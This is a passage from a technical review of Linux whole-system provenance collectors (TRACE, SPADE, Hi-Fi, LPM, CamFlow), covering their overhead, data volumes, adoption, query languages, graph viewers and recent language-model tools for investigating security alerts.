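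Irshad and colleagues write that TRACE supplied enough evidence to detect over 80 percent of the stages. The totals come to 88 of 114, or 77 percent. Excluding seven missed stages raises the figure to 82 percent. The red team blamed four of those misses on a wrong TRACE configuration, and the other three stages went unrecorded because the attackers had killed SPADE. A real defender would have missed all seven too. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because the summary credits the teams with 10 stages in the second exercise, while the table of individual attacks shows 11.

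After the fourth exercise, the developers protected TRACE so that an intruder could no longer simply switch it off. Other gaps were harder to close. Attackers often took over Firefox with attacks that ran entirely in memory, and TRACE could record that the browser had allocated memory but not what the attackers put there.

The analysts did not always find the attacks in the data. In the first and third exercises, at least one team found each recorded stage, but in the fifth the only team found just 1 of the 11 recorded stages. One team on three attacks is a small sample, and the attackers had changed some of their methods. Still, most of the evidence was in the data and the team did not recognise it, which supports the old complaint that provenance systems are weak at query and analysis. The results also leave out false alarms, so they don't show how much work running such a system every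 day would have been.

### TRACE's overhead and data volume

Irshad and colleagues report that the overhead of the Firefox instrumentation alone fell to 18 percent in time and 10 percent in space, averaged over three browser benchmarks. In the first exercises, the instrumentation had made Firefox more than five times slower, mainly because it reported every read and write of shared memory. The later version tracked these inside Firefox and reported only the last link between any two units.

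The figures do not include the overhead of running Linux Audit for the whole machine. The team ran a script that opened Firefox 100 times, which took 133 minutes with the first version of TRACE and 9 minutes with the last. They give no time for the script without TRACE, so the overall overhead is unknown. At the end of the project, they still hoped to reduce it by adding a more efficient logging system inside the kernel.

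The volume of data remained very large. In the first exercise, TRACE recorded almost 1.5 billion events, or 111 GB, in four days. In the last exercise, three machines each produced between 228 and 251 GB in a little over ten days, or about 23 GB per day. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such machines would have to store 23 terabytes every day. The improvements to Firefox made little difference to the volume because instrumented programs accounted for at most 3 percent of the records. Nearly all the rest came from ordinary system calls.

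### Users, maintenance and the datasets

SPADE's clearest commercial result is a licence that Gehani reported on the last slide of his 2022 talk. SRI had licensed a streamlined and extended version of SPADE to AccuKnox, a company that secures containers (packaged applications that share one operating-system kernel). This brought SPADE closer to production than PASS ever came, but it does not show that AccuKnox's customers run whole-system capture. The other uses on the slide are weaker evidence, since Gehani described SPADE's use in building and staging software as anecdotal, and most of the rest was academic: more than 250 citations and other research systems built with SPADE.

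There is no comparable sign that anyone routinely used TRACE itself. Its code is public, but an organisation would have had to instrument its own applications, store the data and find analysts who could interpret it.

Houssel and colleagues counted SPADE as still maintained in 2026, about 18 years after it began. Its current instructions, *Collecting system wide provenance on Linux with Audit*, make the kernel modules optional, so users can run the basic collector without any out-of-tree code. An earlier version of the same page had SPADE build the modules by default. Developers had made 78 forks (personal copies of the code) by the time of the newer page, up from just over 60 in 2022. A fork takes one click, so this is evidence of some continuing interest but not of production use.

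This record suggests that porting was not the main obstacle to adoption. SPADE is free, works with an unmodified Linux kernel and has outlived nearly all its rivals, yet its known users are still mostly researchers. The evidence is imperfect, because organisations had to accept Linux Audit's overhead and gaps in return for easy porting. But plenty of organisations already run Linux Audit and could have built a provenance graph from the logs they were collecting.

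Transparent Computing's datasets spread further than anything else it produced. The programme released long recordings of whole machines from its third and fifth exercises, with a description of the attacks hidden in them. Researchers rarely have such data. One group used the datasets to compare eight methods of shrinking audit logs. Many of the methods removed the same events, so combining them saved less space than expected, and the methods that saved the most space tended to make attacks harder to detect.

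The recordings are still of staged events. The organisers planted some of the weaknesses, and in one ten-day recording from the last exercise, the attackers and other participants used the instrumented programs for only about two hours. A detector that does well on this data can find a particular red team's attacks on a few prepared machines, but it may do worse on a company's own computers.

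## Hi-Fi, LPM and CamFlow: capture through Linux security hooks

SPADE runs on an unmodified kernel because it takes its events from Linux Audit, but it misses anything that Linux Audit leaves out. Hi-Fi, LPM and CamFlow modify the kernel to capture a more complete record. All three use Linux Security Modules (LSM), the set of kernel hooks that security code uses to check access to files, processes and other kernel objects.

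CamFlow is the best test of the reasons given for low adoption, because its designers wrote the 2017 list of faults in earlier collectors and built CamFlow to avoid them. If those faults were the main obstacle, CamFlow should have found users.

### From system calls to security hooks

Collectors such as PASS intercepted system calls. According to Pohly and colleagues, the second version of PASS handled ten calls, and another system, Forensix, handled about 75. Such a collector is only as complete as its list of calls, and Linux often has several calls for the same job. A program can read a file with `read`, which continues from the current position, or with `pread64`, which starts wherever the program asks. Pasquier and colleagues note that a collector has to handle both, and should probably record `pread64` as a change of position followed by an ordinary read.

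Some events involve no system call. In Hi-Fi's hypothetical break-in, for example, the kernel itself starts the PHP interpreter when Alice's web server runs a PHP script. A collector that records only system calls misses the start of the infected program.

Interception is also vulnerable to race conditions. A program usually passes the kernel the memory address of a file name, and the collector reads the name at that address. If another thread changes the name after the collector reads it but before the kernel does, the collector records the wrong file. In 2019, Pasquier and colleagues identified such concurrency problems and the work of porting as the two serious faults in the design of PASS.

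The LSM hooks sit deeper in the kernel, next to the objects being accessed. SELinux, the access-control module in Red Hat's versions of Linux, uses them to decide whether a process may read a file. By the time the hook runs, the kernel has found the actual file, and every ordinary read or write passes through the same hook. A missing hook would let an attacker get around access control, so security researchers have checked the placement repeatedly. Hi-Fi's designers could build on that work, and used about 25 of the roughly 170 hooks. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018) contrasts this approach with SPADE's, which rebuilds a graph from flat audit data and makes it harder to ensure that the graph is complete and correct.

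The hooks still don't cover everything, because developers placed them for access control. In 2017 Georget and colleagues showed that some information can move through the kernel without passing a hook. CamFlow's developers wrote a patch based on that work and have used it since version 0.3.3. Two years later they still knew of no proof that any collector captures provenance completely and correctly.

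### Hi-Fi and LPM

Pohly and colleagues tested Hi-Fi with simulated malware on three virtual machines. They attacked the second machine from the first, and the malware then spread to the third by itself. Among other things, it changed a start-up script, infected a system program and added a scheduled task. Every kind of behaviour left a trace in the log. The researchers found the traces by hand, after filtering the log to show only the program they had attacked and its descendants. The search would be much harder for an administrator who didn't yet know which program was at fault.

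An early prototype of Hi-Fi produced a steady stream of records even when the machine was idle. The program that saved Hi-Fi's log had to read the log first, and Hi-Fi recorded each read, which gave the program a new record to read. The developers solved this by marking the program as opaque, so that Hi-Fi recorded only the program's significant changes to the file system. CamFlow later used the same idea.

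Hi-Fi's worst limitation for a company was that it could not run alongside SELinux. Anyone who installed Hi-Fi had to turn off the SELinux rules, which protected the rest of the machine and could have protected Hi-Fi's own log.

In Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), Bates and colleagues avoided this conflict by placing a provenance hook directly beneath each security hook. The kernel calls the provenance hook only after the security module has allowed the operation, so the graph contains no attempts that SELinux blocked. The group moved Hi-Fi to LPM by changing 723 of its 2,278 lines, mostly to rename functions.

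*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) added digital signatures to network packets so that machines running LPM can trust what they record about each other's traffic. A machine drops any packet whose signature is wrong. LPM also blocks an operation if it cannot create a record of it, for example because memory has run out. This protects the log from silent gaps, but on a company's server a fault in the collector can stop the applications.

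By the time of CamFlow, Linux had begun to let security modules run side by side, so CamFlow could use the existing hooks without duplicating them. To run alongside SELinux, it still needed an extra pointer in some of the kernel's own data structures. Pasquier and colleagues called this the only exception to their rule of keeping CamFlow self-contained.

### One file read in CamFlow

Suppose the payroll script calls `read` on salaries.csv on a machine where CamFlow is recording everything. The kernel checks the ordinary file permissions and then calls the security modules in a fixed order, with CamFlow last. If SELinux denies access, the call fails before CamFlow can record it.

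Otherwise CamFlow checks the data it attached to the file and to the script's process when the kernel allocated them, to see whether the current settings require a record. If they do, the read adds three elements to the graph: a new version of the process, an edge for the read, and an edge linking the new version of the process to the old one. Opening the file adds more, because CamFlow also records the permission checks on the directories along its path.

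CamFlow writes these records in compact binary form to a relay buffer, an area of kernel memory that programs can read like a file. A background program called camflowd collects the records, converts them to a text format based on the PROV model or to SPADE's format, and writes them to a log or streams them to another machine. During startup, before the relay buffer exists, CamFlow keeps records in a separate boot buffer.

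If camflowd falls behind, the buffer can fill up. Events may then be lost, leaving a graph with missing nodes and edges, according to the documentation on the CamFlow project site, which includes a command to check for this. The sample settings provide a buffer of about 8 MB. The stored graph can therefore have gaps, most likely when the machine is busiest, even if the hooks catch every access. LPM's designers preferred to stop the application in such a case, whereas CamFlow lets it continue.

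Adding application-level information to the provenance record also takes less work in CamFlow than it did in PASSv2. An administrator can change one line in a web server's configuration to send its log messages to a special CamFlow file. CamFlow attaches each message to the version of the process that wrote it, without changes to the web server's code. The messages help an analyst see, for instance, that an exchange over a socket was a particular visitor's request.

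CamFlow joins the graphs of different machines much as TRACE does, but packet by packet. It identifies each packet by its addresses, ports, sequence number and other fields that stay the same in transit. Hi-Fi and LPM instead add extra information to the packets. Pasquier and colleagues thought this tended to cause compatibility problems in LPM's case. CamFlow's method needs extra work where a router rewrites addresses, as most home and many office routers do.

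### Runtime overhead

The table gives the main measurements for whole-system capture. The groups used different machines and kernels, so differences of a few percentage points between collectors mean little.

| Collector | Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi, 2012 | Most single system calls | under 1% |
| Hi-Fi, 2012 | The `read` call | up to 6% |
| Hi-Fi, 2012 | A workload dominated by input and output | under 3% |
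| Hi-Fi on LPM, 2014 | Building the Linux kernel | 2.2% |
| CamFlow, 2017 | Building the Linux kernel | 2% |
| CamFlow, 2017 | Simulated mail server | 11% |
| CamFlow, 2017 | Apache web server | 12% |
| CamFlow, 2017 | Memcached, an in-memory cache | 5–15% |
| CamFlow, 2017 | Redis, an in-memory database | 4–22% |
| CamFlow, 2017 | PHP and Python benchmarks | under 1% |

Bates and colleagues report a best-case overhead of "as little as 2.7%" for the 2015 version of LPM. In one set of tests in the 2014 report, most system calls came out more than 20 percent faster with capture on than without it. The group attributed this to experimental error, and an error that large makes differences of 1 or 2 percent in the other tests hard to trust.

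CamFlow can slow individual system calls a great deal. The `stat` call, which returns a file's size and dates, took twice as long because CamFlow records three relations for it. But it still took less than a microsecond, and most programs spend little of their time in such calls. Building the kernel took 442 seconds with CamFlow and 433 without it.

Servers make far more calls for the work they do. Apache handled 8,235 requests per second without capture and 7,269 with it, so a company would need about 13 percent more servers for the same traffic. Redis would need about 29 percent more for its slowest operation, removing an item from a list. Pasquier and colleagues measured these workloads against a kernel that already contained CamFlow but wasn't recording, so the overhead compared with an ordinary kernel may be a little higher.

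This overhead is no great obstacle on a developer's machine or in a scientific computation, but a company that runs thousands of database servers would want something valuable in return. The mail-server test suggests that CamFlow did not reduce the overhead much, since the second version of PASS had slowed a similar test by 11.5 percent eight years earlier.

### Selective capture

Selective capture records only chosen files, processes, users or kinds of event. This reduces the amount of data and often the overhead. In selective mode, CamFlow slowed the mail-server test by 6 percent instead of 11.

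Bates and colleagues built a selective module for LPM called Provenance Walls. SELinux gives every process and file a label, and its rules show which labels an application has to trust. An administrator can use these rules to list the labels the application should not trust, since an attack would have to begin at a process or file with one of them. Provenance Walls then records an event only if one of the objects involved has a label on that list.

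The group reports that Provenance Walls reduced storage by up to 74 percent compared with the Hi-Fi module on LPM. The evaluation gives timings but no storage measurements, so it's unclear which workload produced that maximum or what a typical saving would be. Creating a file took 76 percent longer even when the event was not on the list, because the module had to compare the new file's label with all 2,015 entries. A kernel build took only 2.8 percent longer at most.

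Provenance Walls also crashed the kernel during one standard benchmark, and the group was still investigating the cause when it wrote its report. Such a crash is acceptable in a prototype, but on a production server it would take down every application on the machine.

CamFlow offers finer choices through a configuration file, in which an administrator can select a file, program, user, group, container, network address or SELinux label. CamFlow can record only the selected object's direct exchanges, or follow the data onwards to every object that receives it.

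In the payroll example, the administrator could tell CamFlow to follow salaries.csv. It would record the script reading the file, then the summary, the mail program and the socket, and ignore everything unrelated. This is enough to find out where the salary data went, but not where the figures in the summary came from. If the script had read holidays.csv before it opened salaries.csv, CamFlow would have no record of that read because it would not yet have been following the script.

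Pasquier and colleagues describe this as the difference between confidentiality and integrity. The collector must record every flow out of the file to protect a secret, and every flow into it to check a result. They warn that users must understand which records their purpose requires before leaving any out.

They measured a modest saving by repeatedly downloading Google's home page with wget, a command-line download program. Each run produced 12.45 kB of provenance with everything recorded and 9.98 kB without directories and permission checks, a 20 percent reduction. They write that the data could shrink by several orders of magnitude if only a few applications or one user's actions were of interest, but they report no measurement of such a case.

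Like PASS, CamFlow can merge repeated events, such as several reads of the same file by one process. The project site warns against this for security audits, where the number and timing of the reads may matter.

Selective capture works well for someone who knows the question in advance, such as a company that has to show where its customers' data goes. Someone investigating a break-in usually doesn't know what to track beforehand. If Alice had tracked only her customer database, she would have saved storage but lost the whole-system record that Hi-Fi's designers wanted, and CamFlow might have missed the background process that revealed the worm.

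Even CamFlow's sample settings leave whole-system capture off, and they mark bash, the usual Linux command shell, as opaque. Users typically began with one process or a small group, then built a small application, and only then moved to whole-system capture, because the amount of data could be "daunting". Some users may have stopped before the last step.

One use for selective capture resembled data-loss prevention software, which companies already buy to try to stop employees from sending confidential files outside. Bates and colleagues describe the available products as hard to configure and prone to failure. Many search outgoing messages for patterns such as credit-card numbers. The group's file-transfer program looked up a file's ancestors in the provenance graph and blocked the transfer if any were confidential. The check took tens of milliseconds, but would take longer as the graph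 grew.

CamFlow's designers found a faster method, which is to mark the confidential file and have CamFlow pass the mark to every process and file that receives data from it. Before data leaves the machine, the program only has to check for the mark, which takes the same time however long the machine has been running. But a company that uses marks can block a transfer without storing the provenance graph, so storing it becomes optional, useful for investigating the attempt later.

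### A storage example

In 2019, Pasquier and colleagues cited rates of several thousand graph elements (nodes and edges) per second. At a more cautious 2,000 per second, one machine would produce about 173 million elements a day, and 1,000 machines would produce about 173 billion.

This can be converted to bytes using the sample node and edge in the 2017 CamFlow paper, each of which is roughly 400 characters long in CamFlow's text format. Colleagues of the CamFlow group compressed graphs in this format to 8 percent of their size. The last row also applies LPM's best saving of 74 percent, though nobody has shown that the two savings can be fully combined.

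| | One machine, per day | 1,000 machines, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Graph elements | 173 million | 173 billion |
| Size as text | 69 GB | 69 TB |
| Size after compression | 5.5 GB | 5.5 TB |
| Compressed, with 74% less data | 1.4 GB | 1.4 TB |

Each TRACE machine produced 23 GB a day in DARPA's last exercise. That falls between the text and compressed figures, so the estimate seems reasonable. A laptop that sits idle overnight would produce less, and a busy server could produce much more.

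How long a company has to keep the data matters as much as the daily amount. Ma and colleagues note that large logs are a particular problem in defending against advanced attackers, because their malware tends to stay hidden on a machine for a long time. A year of compressed provenance comes to about 2 TB per machine, or 2,000 TB for the whole company. One machine's share would fit on a single ordinary disk, and a large company could afford to store the total if it had a good reason. Searching the record is probably a bigger problem than storing it, because a year of data contains about 63 billion graph elements per machine, and an investigator may have to follow a path through all of them.

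### Porting, packages and the effort to enter official Linux

CamFlow was much easier to maintain than its predecessors. Pasquier and colleagues counted 87 existing kernel files changed by PASS, 74 by LPM and 9 by CamFlow. They had given up on maintaining PASS and LPM, but they kept CamFlow working through ten kernel updates between November 2016 and February 2017, seven of which required no changes. The largest update, from Linux 4.4.38 to 4.9, required changes to 17 lines of CamFlow's own code. They estimated that moving between major kernel versions took a few hours in total.

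CamFlow's developers hoped eventually to have provenance capture included in official Linux. In 2014 Bates and colleagues were already seeking this for LPM, either in the official kernel or in the versions that companies such as Red Hat distribute. Kernel developers who change an internal interface normally update the official code that depends on it, so inclusion in the official kernel would have left the provenance researchers with far less porting to do. Linux vendors could also have shipped the collector with their ordinary kernels and supported it.

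Neither collector became part of official Linux. According to the CamFlow site, users still need to install a special CamFlow kernel or build one themselves. It is unclear whether either group ever formally submitted its code to the kernel's maintainers. The 2014 and 2017 papers mention the aim of inclusion in official Linux but report no submission, and the 2019 paper no longer mentions that aim.

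The CamFlow developers maintained their own version for several years. They released CamFlow 0.3.7 in October 2017, 0.4.6 in January 2019 and 0.8.0 on 29 November 2021. The next day they built a package of Linux 5.15.5 for Fedora 35, which they published through Cloudsmith, a package-hosting company. Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, is the only one for which the project offers ready-made packages.

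The newest public CamFlow package appears to be Cloudsmith's copy of Linux 6.0.5 for Fedora 36, built on 31 October 2022. Fedora supports each release for about 13 months and stopped updating version 36 in May 2023. Someone who installed that package today would have a kernel without the security fixes released after October 2022. CamFlow thus ended up in a similar position to PASS, although porting it took hours rather than months.

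The site's explanation is that CamFlow is an academic project that lacks the resources for extensive testing and is tested mostly on virtual machines. It asks users with problems to contact one researcher, Thomas Pasquier, and the packages were also uploaded from his account. A researcher may have good reasons to stop after eight years, such as new projects, graduating students or expiring grants. A company that depended on CamFlow would then have had to take over the work.

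Judging by the download figures, few people seem to have depended on CamFlow. One page of Cloudsmith's package list shows 25 of 115 packages, with between 2 and 129 downloads each. The main CamFlow package on that page had 100. Some of these downloads were probably automatic tests or repeated installations by the same person, and the count leaves out people who built CamFlow from source. On ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, *CamFlow/camflow-dev* has 26 stars (bookmarks by other users) and 15 copies of the code, compared with 78 copies for SPADE.

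### What a company would still have had to accept

CamFlow arguably solved the earlier technical problems. Its overhead was small for many workloads, its developers could port it in hours, users could limit the data it captured, and graphs from different machines could be joined. In 2019 its developers could fairly say that the capture mechanism existed and that organisations needed a reason to use it.

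But easier porting mostly helped the people who maintained CamFlow. A company that wanted to install it still faced the main difficulty, which was replacing the kernel on every machine with one from a university project. After every security fix, it would have to wait for a new CamFlow package or build the kernel itself. A software vendor could refuse to help with a problem on a kernel it had never tested. Many companies pay for Red Hat Enterprise Linux or a similar product so that somebody else is responsible for the kernel, and CamFlow's packages didn't cover those products.

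Such a company would also have had to test the collector on its own hardware, choose buffer sizes, watch for lost events and build storage for the graph. The CamFlow group had written or begun some applications, including an intrusion detector, a compliance checker and CamQuery. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* describes CamQuery, which analyses the graph as the kernel produces it. These applications were also research prototypes, and few security managers would replace the kernel on a thousand servers to try one.

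The need for a custom kernel is a weaker explanation for large cloud companies. Pasquier and colleagues designed CamFlow with them in mind. The cloud provider would run the modified kernel and sell the provenance stream to its customers, who could check where their data went. Several of these companies already build their own kernels and employ kernel developers, so a few hours of porting per release would have added little work. The 2017 paper names no provider that adopted the idea. Perhaps the providers disliked the 12 percent overhead on web servers, or saw no sign that customers would pay for it.

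SPADE's history also suggests that the kernel wasn't the only obstacle to adoption, since SPADE doesn't need a custom one and still has few known users outside research. SPADE's record has gaps, however, and CamFlow needs a kernel that vendors don't support. Until recently, no collector captured provenance through the security hooks on a vendor-supported kernel. eBPF programs can now attach to the same hooks in an ordinary kernel, but a company still has to pay for the same storage and search the same graph.

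## Query languages and graph viewers

An organisation that had installed a collector and paid for storage would still have needed a way to get answers from the graph. The database had to find the relevant nodes in reasonable time, and then someone had to interpret them. If either step was too hard, few people would have used even a perfect collector.

### An ancestry query

The most common question about a provenance graph is how something came to be the way it is. For the payroll example, the analyst starts at the socket and collects everything it depends on:

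```
answer   = {the socket}
frontier = {the socket}
while frontier is not empty:
    found    = every node that an arrow from frontier points to
    frontier = found, minus anything already in answer
    answer   = answer plus frontier
return answer
```

In the simple graph, this returns five nodes after four steps. Real programs also load libraries and settings, and other programs wrote those files. Suppose that every process depends on 20 files, and that a different process wrote each file. The answer then grows like this:

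| Step | New nodes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the socket | 1 |
| 1 | 1 process | 2 |
| 2 | 20 files | 22 |
| 3 | 20 processes | 42 |
| 4 | 400 files | 442 |
| 5 | 400 processes | 842 |
| 6 | 8,000 files | 8,842 |

Real answers grow more slowly because programs share many of their libraries, so the search keeps reaching nodes it has already found, but they still get very large. In 2006 the PASS group took part in the First Provenance Challenge, in which research teams ran the same brain-imaging workflow and tried to answer the same nine questions about it. To answer the first question, PASS had to find the history of one output image. *PASSing the provenance challenge* (Holland, Seltzer and colleagues, 2007) reports that PASS returned nearly 5,000 objects, or more than five megabytes of text, even after the group's software had removed some 68,000 duplicates and uninformative versions.

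Much of the answer described how someone had compiled the imaging software. A compiler option may change the image, so these details can matter, but most people asking the question would not have wanted to read them.

The analyst also can't know in advance how many steps the search will need, and in a relational database each step is another join. SQL, the standard language for such databases, has been able to repeat a join since 1999. In *Choosing a Data Model and Query Language for Provenance*, Holland, Braun and colleagues (2008) found this feature complex and awkward, especially for a query that also sets conditions on the nodes along the way. One of their examples was a search for every document derived from a program with "Microsoft" in its name.

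The alternatives had other problems. XML arranges data as a tree, so it has no natural place for a file derived from several others. SPARQL queries graphs, but it could not follow paths of arbitrary length until a later version. Seven of the nine challenge questions involved paths. Of the two teams that relied on relational databases, one could not answer the question comparing two runs, and the other had to build its own tool for recursive queries. Archer and Delcambre, in *A Conceptual Model and Predicate Language for Data Selection and Projection*, also describe relational queries over provenance as complex and error-prone.

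These complaints are mostly about the query language. *Deciding How to Store Provenance*, an early technical report by Muniswamy-Reddy, had argued that databases were the best place for provenance because they already offered indexes and queries. The 2008 paper leaves the choice of storage open, so a better query language could in principle be built on an ordinary database.

### Query tools for PASS and SPADE

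The PASS group had spent little time on queries before the challenge. They made the records available through Berkeley DB and expected other people to build the query tools. For the challenge they quickly wrote a command-line tool called nq, which could follow ancestors and filter the results. Queries for descendants were slow because nq had to scan the whole database. The group had designed an index for these queries but never built it.

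To compare two runs of the workflow, the group printed both histories, each about 110,000 lines long, and ran a standard program that lists the differences. Its output was about 11,000 lines long and included the change the question was about, but also the text editor someone had used to make it and a lot of noise from inconsistent numbering. Holland and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to optimise query performance without knowing what people would ask.

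Their next attempt was PQL, a path query language based on Lorel, a language for loosely structured data. A PQL query describes a path by the names of its edges and can repeat a step any number of times. An edge called `input` leads from an object to something it came from, and `input-of` follows the same edge the other way. A query can also store a path and compare it with another. The group had watched computational scientists at work and found that they often wanted to identify files that had gone through the same processing steps, which requires comparing the files' paths.

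PQL made such questions easier to express, but users still had to learn a new language and know which edge names to use. The 2008 paper reports no query times and no user tests. Carata and colleagues' 2014 overview gives figures for the capture overhead of PASSv2 and SPADE but lists their query overhead as unavailable. The builders had measured how much capture slowed a machine much more carefully than how long queries took.

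Carata and colleagues distinguish directed provenance queries, in which the user writes a precise question, from exploratory ones, in which she browses the graph for patterns. They describe SPADE as mainly supporting directed queries, with limited support for exploration. Its graph database and modules for simplifying graphs help an analyst who can name a suspicious file or process, but one who doesn't know where to start needs a way to browse or software that flags anything unusual.

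### CamQuery

Forensic queries can take hours or days even in an organisation with only 150 workstations, according to earlier work that *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* cites. CamQuery avoids the wait by running queries while CamFlow is still recording. The developer writes each query in advance as a small program, which runs every time a new node or edge appears.

One such program passes on CamFlow's marks for confidential files, which are called labels. On the payroll machine it works like this:

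1. An administrator attaches the label "confidential" to salaries.csv.
2. The payroll script reads the file, and CamQuery copies the label to the script.
3. The script writes summary.txt, and CamQuery copies the label to the summary.
4. The mail program reads the summary and receives the label too.
5. When the mail program tries to send data through the socket, the label reaches the socket and CamQuery raises a warning or blocks the operation.

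This works because CamFlow publishes every flow into an object before any flow out of it, so the label always arrives in time.

The data-loss check built on LPM searched a stored graph and took at least 21 milliseconds when the graph had 6.5 million nodes. With CamQuery, a `read` call took 0.36 microseconds, compared with 0.35 for capture alone and 0.22 on an unmodified kernel, so the check added about 0.01 microseconds.

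The table gives the results for longer workloads. The percentages include the overhead of capture and use the unmodified kernel as the baseline.

| Workload | Unmodified kernel | Capture only | With the check in the kernel | With the check in an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacking the Linux source code | 14.98 s | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Building the Linux kernel | 402 s | 2% | 4% | 6% |
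| Simulated mail server | 127 s | 14% | 15% | 16% |

A company that already accepted the overhead of capture would hardly notice one such check. But a heavier query, which signed every part of the graph so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, slowed the mail server by 78 percent. Overhead also rises in proportion to the number of queries, though few companies would run dozens at once.

Only a query inside the kernel can stop an operation before it happens. A query in an ordinary program can raise an alarm shortly afterwards, but a mistake in it is less likely to crash the machine. Either way, the developer writes C code. The data-loss check needs only about 40 lines, but they refer to some of the kernel's event types. CamQuery has no simpler language for administrators, because its designers thought such languages should belong to individual applications.

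CamQuery solves the speed problem only for questions thought of in advance. As with selective capture, an investigator who learns what to ask after a break-in still needs a stored graph and a way to read it.

### Orbiter and InProv

The first PASS prototype came with a graphical browser. The group later built Orbiter for large graphs, which Macko and Seltzer compare to an online map in *Provenance Map Orbiter*. The user first sees a few large boxes, each standing for a process and everything connected with it. Zooming into a box reveals the processes and files inside, some of which are boxes themselves. Orbiter only had to arrange the open boxes, so it could handle graphs with tens of thousands of nodes, while standard layout programs became impractical after a few thousand.

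Macko and Seltzer made a good argument for browsing the graph. A scientist who queries for all the ancestors of a result won't see an error log that one of the steps produced, because the result doesn't depend on the log. Someone looking at the whole run might notice it. They also considered writing queries too difficult and error-prone for most end users.

A second viewer, InProv, was based on interviews with seven provenance experts. The experts could analyse small parts of a graph, but they usually had to read the raw data line by line to understand a whole system. Even a five-minute compilation under PASS produced 46,100 nodes and 157,455 edges. An early version of InProv grouped nodes by how closely they were connected, and one expert did not recognise a recording of their own work.

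InProv's developers then grouped nodes by time. A computer's activity comes in bursts, so InProv starts a new group after each long pause and draws the group as a ring, with lines across the middle showing dependencies. Where possible, it limits each group to 50 nodes, about as many as the developers had seen users handle. Security engineers later also gave 50 nodes as their limit for a single alarm.

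*Evaluation of Filesystem Provenance Visualization Tools* (Borkin, Yeh and colleagues, 2013) compared Orbiter and InProv. The 27 participants, all from Harvard, were 13 professional IT staff, 10 scientists and 4 provenance experts. All were familiar with Linux or Unix and received a short introduction to provenance and both viewers. Each participant then did eight tasks, alternating between the viewers, with a limit of five minutes per task.

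In some tasks, participants had to find a particular node, such as the process that aligned a patient's medical images. In others, they had to work out what had happened, such as which application a user had started before her computer began "acting weird". Half of the graphs were small, with 42 to 346 nodes, and half were large, with 1,192 to 5,480. For about half of the participants, both viewers grouped the nodes by time. For the rest, both used Orbiter's original method, which follows the order in which processes started one another.

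| Graph and grouping | Correct with InProv | Correct with Orbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Small, by process | 69% | 73% |
| Small, by time | 93% | 93% |
| Large, by process | 38% | 38% |
| Large, by time | 89% | 61% |

The grouping mattered more than the drawing style. With the original grouping, participants failed most of the tasks on large graphs in both viewers. With groups based on time, they were right much more often and took just over half as long. InProv's rings helped only on large graphs, where participants averaged 167 seconds, compared with 206 for Orbiter. Most wrong answers came from participants running out of time, and others came from participants getting lost among the nested groups.

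The study supports the complaint that ordinary graph drawings were too hard to use, since trained people often failed on graphs far smaller than those produced by an hour of normal recording. It also shows that a better design could help a great deal. Nearly half of the participants were IT staff, so the results are probably relevant to system administrators who are new to provenance.

The study by Borkin and colleagues provides much less evidence about professional security analysts, because none of the participants had that job and nobody used the viewers for longer than an hour. The researchers also chose a recording that contained the answer and told people what to look for, while a real analyst may face a false alarm and a graph a thousand times as large. They didn't compare the viewers with a searchable log or a written query, so the study can't show whether people would have done better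 without a graph.

The developers hoped a better viewer would encourage people to adopt provenance systems. Six years later, Pasquier and colleagues still listed turning a detailed graph into a short explanation as an unsolved problem. They liked one experiment that drew the history of someone's fitness data as a comic strip, but warned that any summary might leave out what a forensic investigator needs.

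### Language models as readers

Since 2025, researchers have used large language models to turn plain-English questions into database queries, so users don't have to learn PQL or SQL. Researchers have also used the models to read the query results and write an account of what happened.

*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) covers the first use, but for records of scientific workflows rather than whole systems. It proposes testing a model on a set of questions with known answers. The model can return the results, a summary or just the query. Returning just the query uses the least text and therefore costs less, and someone who knows the database can read the query and run it again.

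Written accounts are harder to check. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined reports that an earlier system, OCR-APT, produced from recordings of DARPA's Transparent Computing exercises. OCR-APT gives a model the suspicious parts of a provenance graph and has it describe the attack. In one recording, the model mistook `vmstat`, a routine program that displays memory use, for part of an attacker's reconnaissance, and a scheduled backup of the machine's package records for an attempt to gain privileges and remain on the system. The final report assigned only 3 of 16 known traces of the attack to the correct stage, and 3 of 7 in another recording.

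Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to missing context. The model had no information about what was normal on that machine, and it assessed each fragment without access to its earlier findings. Their system, ANCHOR, supplies a record of normal behaviour and a running list of high-confidence findings. It recovered more of the attack traces than earlier systems and assigned them to stages more accurately, and the record of normal behaviour contributed most to these gains. They describe the cost of analysing a full day of audit data as "dollar-level", which suggests a few dollars at most. Even at one dollar per machine per day, a company with 1,000 machines would pay $365,000 a year to analyse all its audit data.

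Using a model only after an alarm is much cheaper. *HunterAgent* (2026) reports an average of $0.19 and 43 seconds per investigation. The system uses a model to propose what the attacker did and conventional software to check the proposal against fixed rules. With an older open model, Llama 3, 85 percent of what the system reported was still correct, which suggests that the rules catch many of the model's mistakes. Two detection systems without language models took 7 and 11 seconds but were less accurate.

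*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from production, based on work with the security centre of an internet company that serves billions of people. SherAgent follows nearly the same loop as the ancestry query above, but a language model chooses which nodes to keep in the frontier. The model fills in a prepared SQL query, reads the command lines and web addresses in the results, drops what looks irrelevant and continues from the rest. This keeps the answer from growing at every step.

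The model can also work around missing records. In one case, a Python program had contacted a malicious address, but the log didn't show which script it was running. An ordinary backward search ended at harmless programs. SherAgent found a command that renamed a text file to a Python script, and traced that file to a downloaded archive. Because such a step is inferred from names without a recorded dependency, an analyst has more reason to check it.

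In experiments, SherAgent completed 92.2 percent of investigations successfully, compared with about 61 percent for the company's earlier language-model tool and 29 percent for the best academic system tested. Each investigation took less than four minutes and cost less than $0.10. The company then used it routinely to process 53,849 alerts over several months. Staff checked ten cases a day, 980 in all, and found more than 96 percent correct.

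This reduces the amount of reading. Most of the attacks in the company's alerts had only 3 to 10 steps, and a person needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one. But some of the work has moved to checking the model. The company's earlier tool had a high self-reported success rate, but a manual audit in January 2026 found that only 64.7 percent of its investigations were right. Many of its wrong reports were plausible enough to need careful reading.

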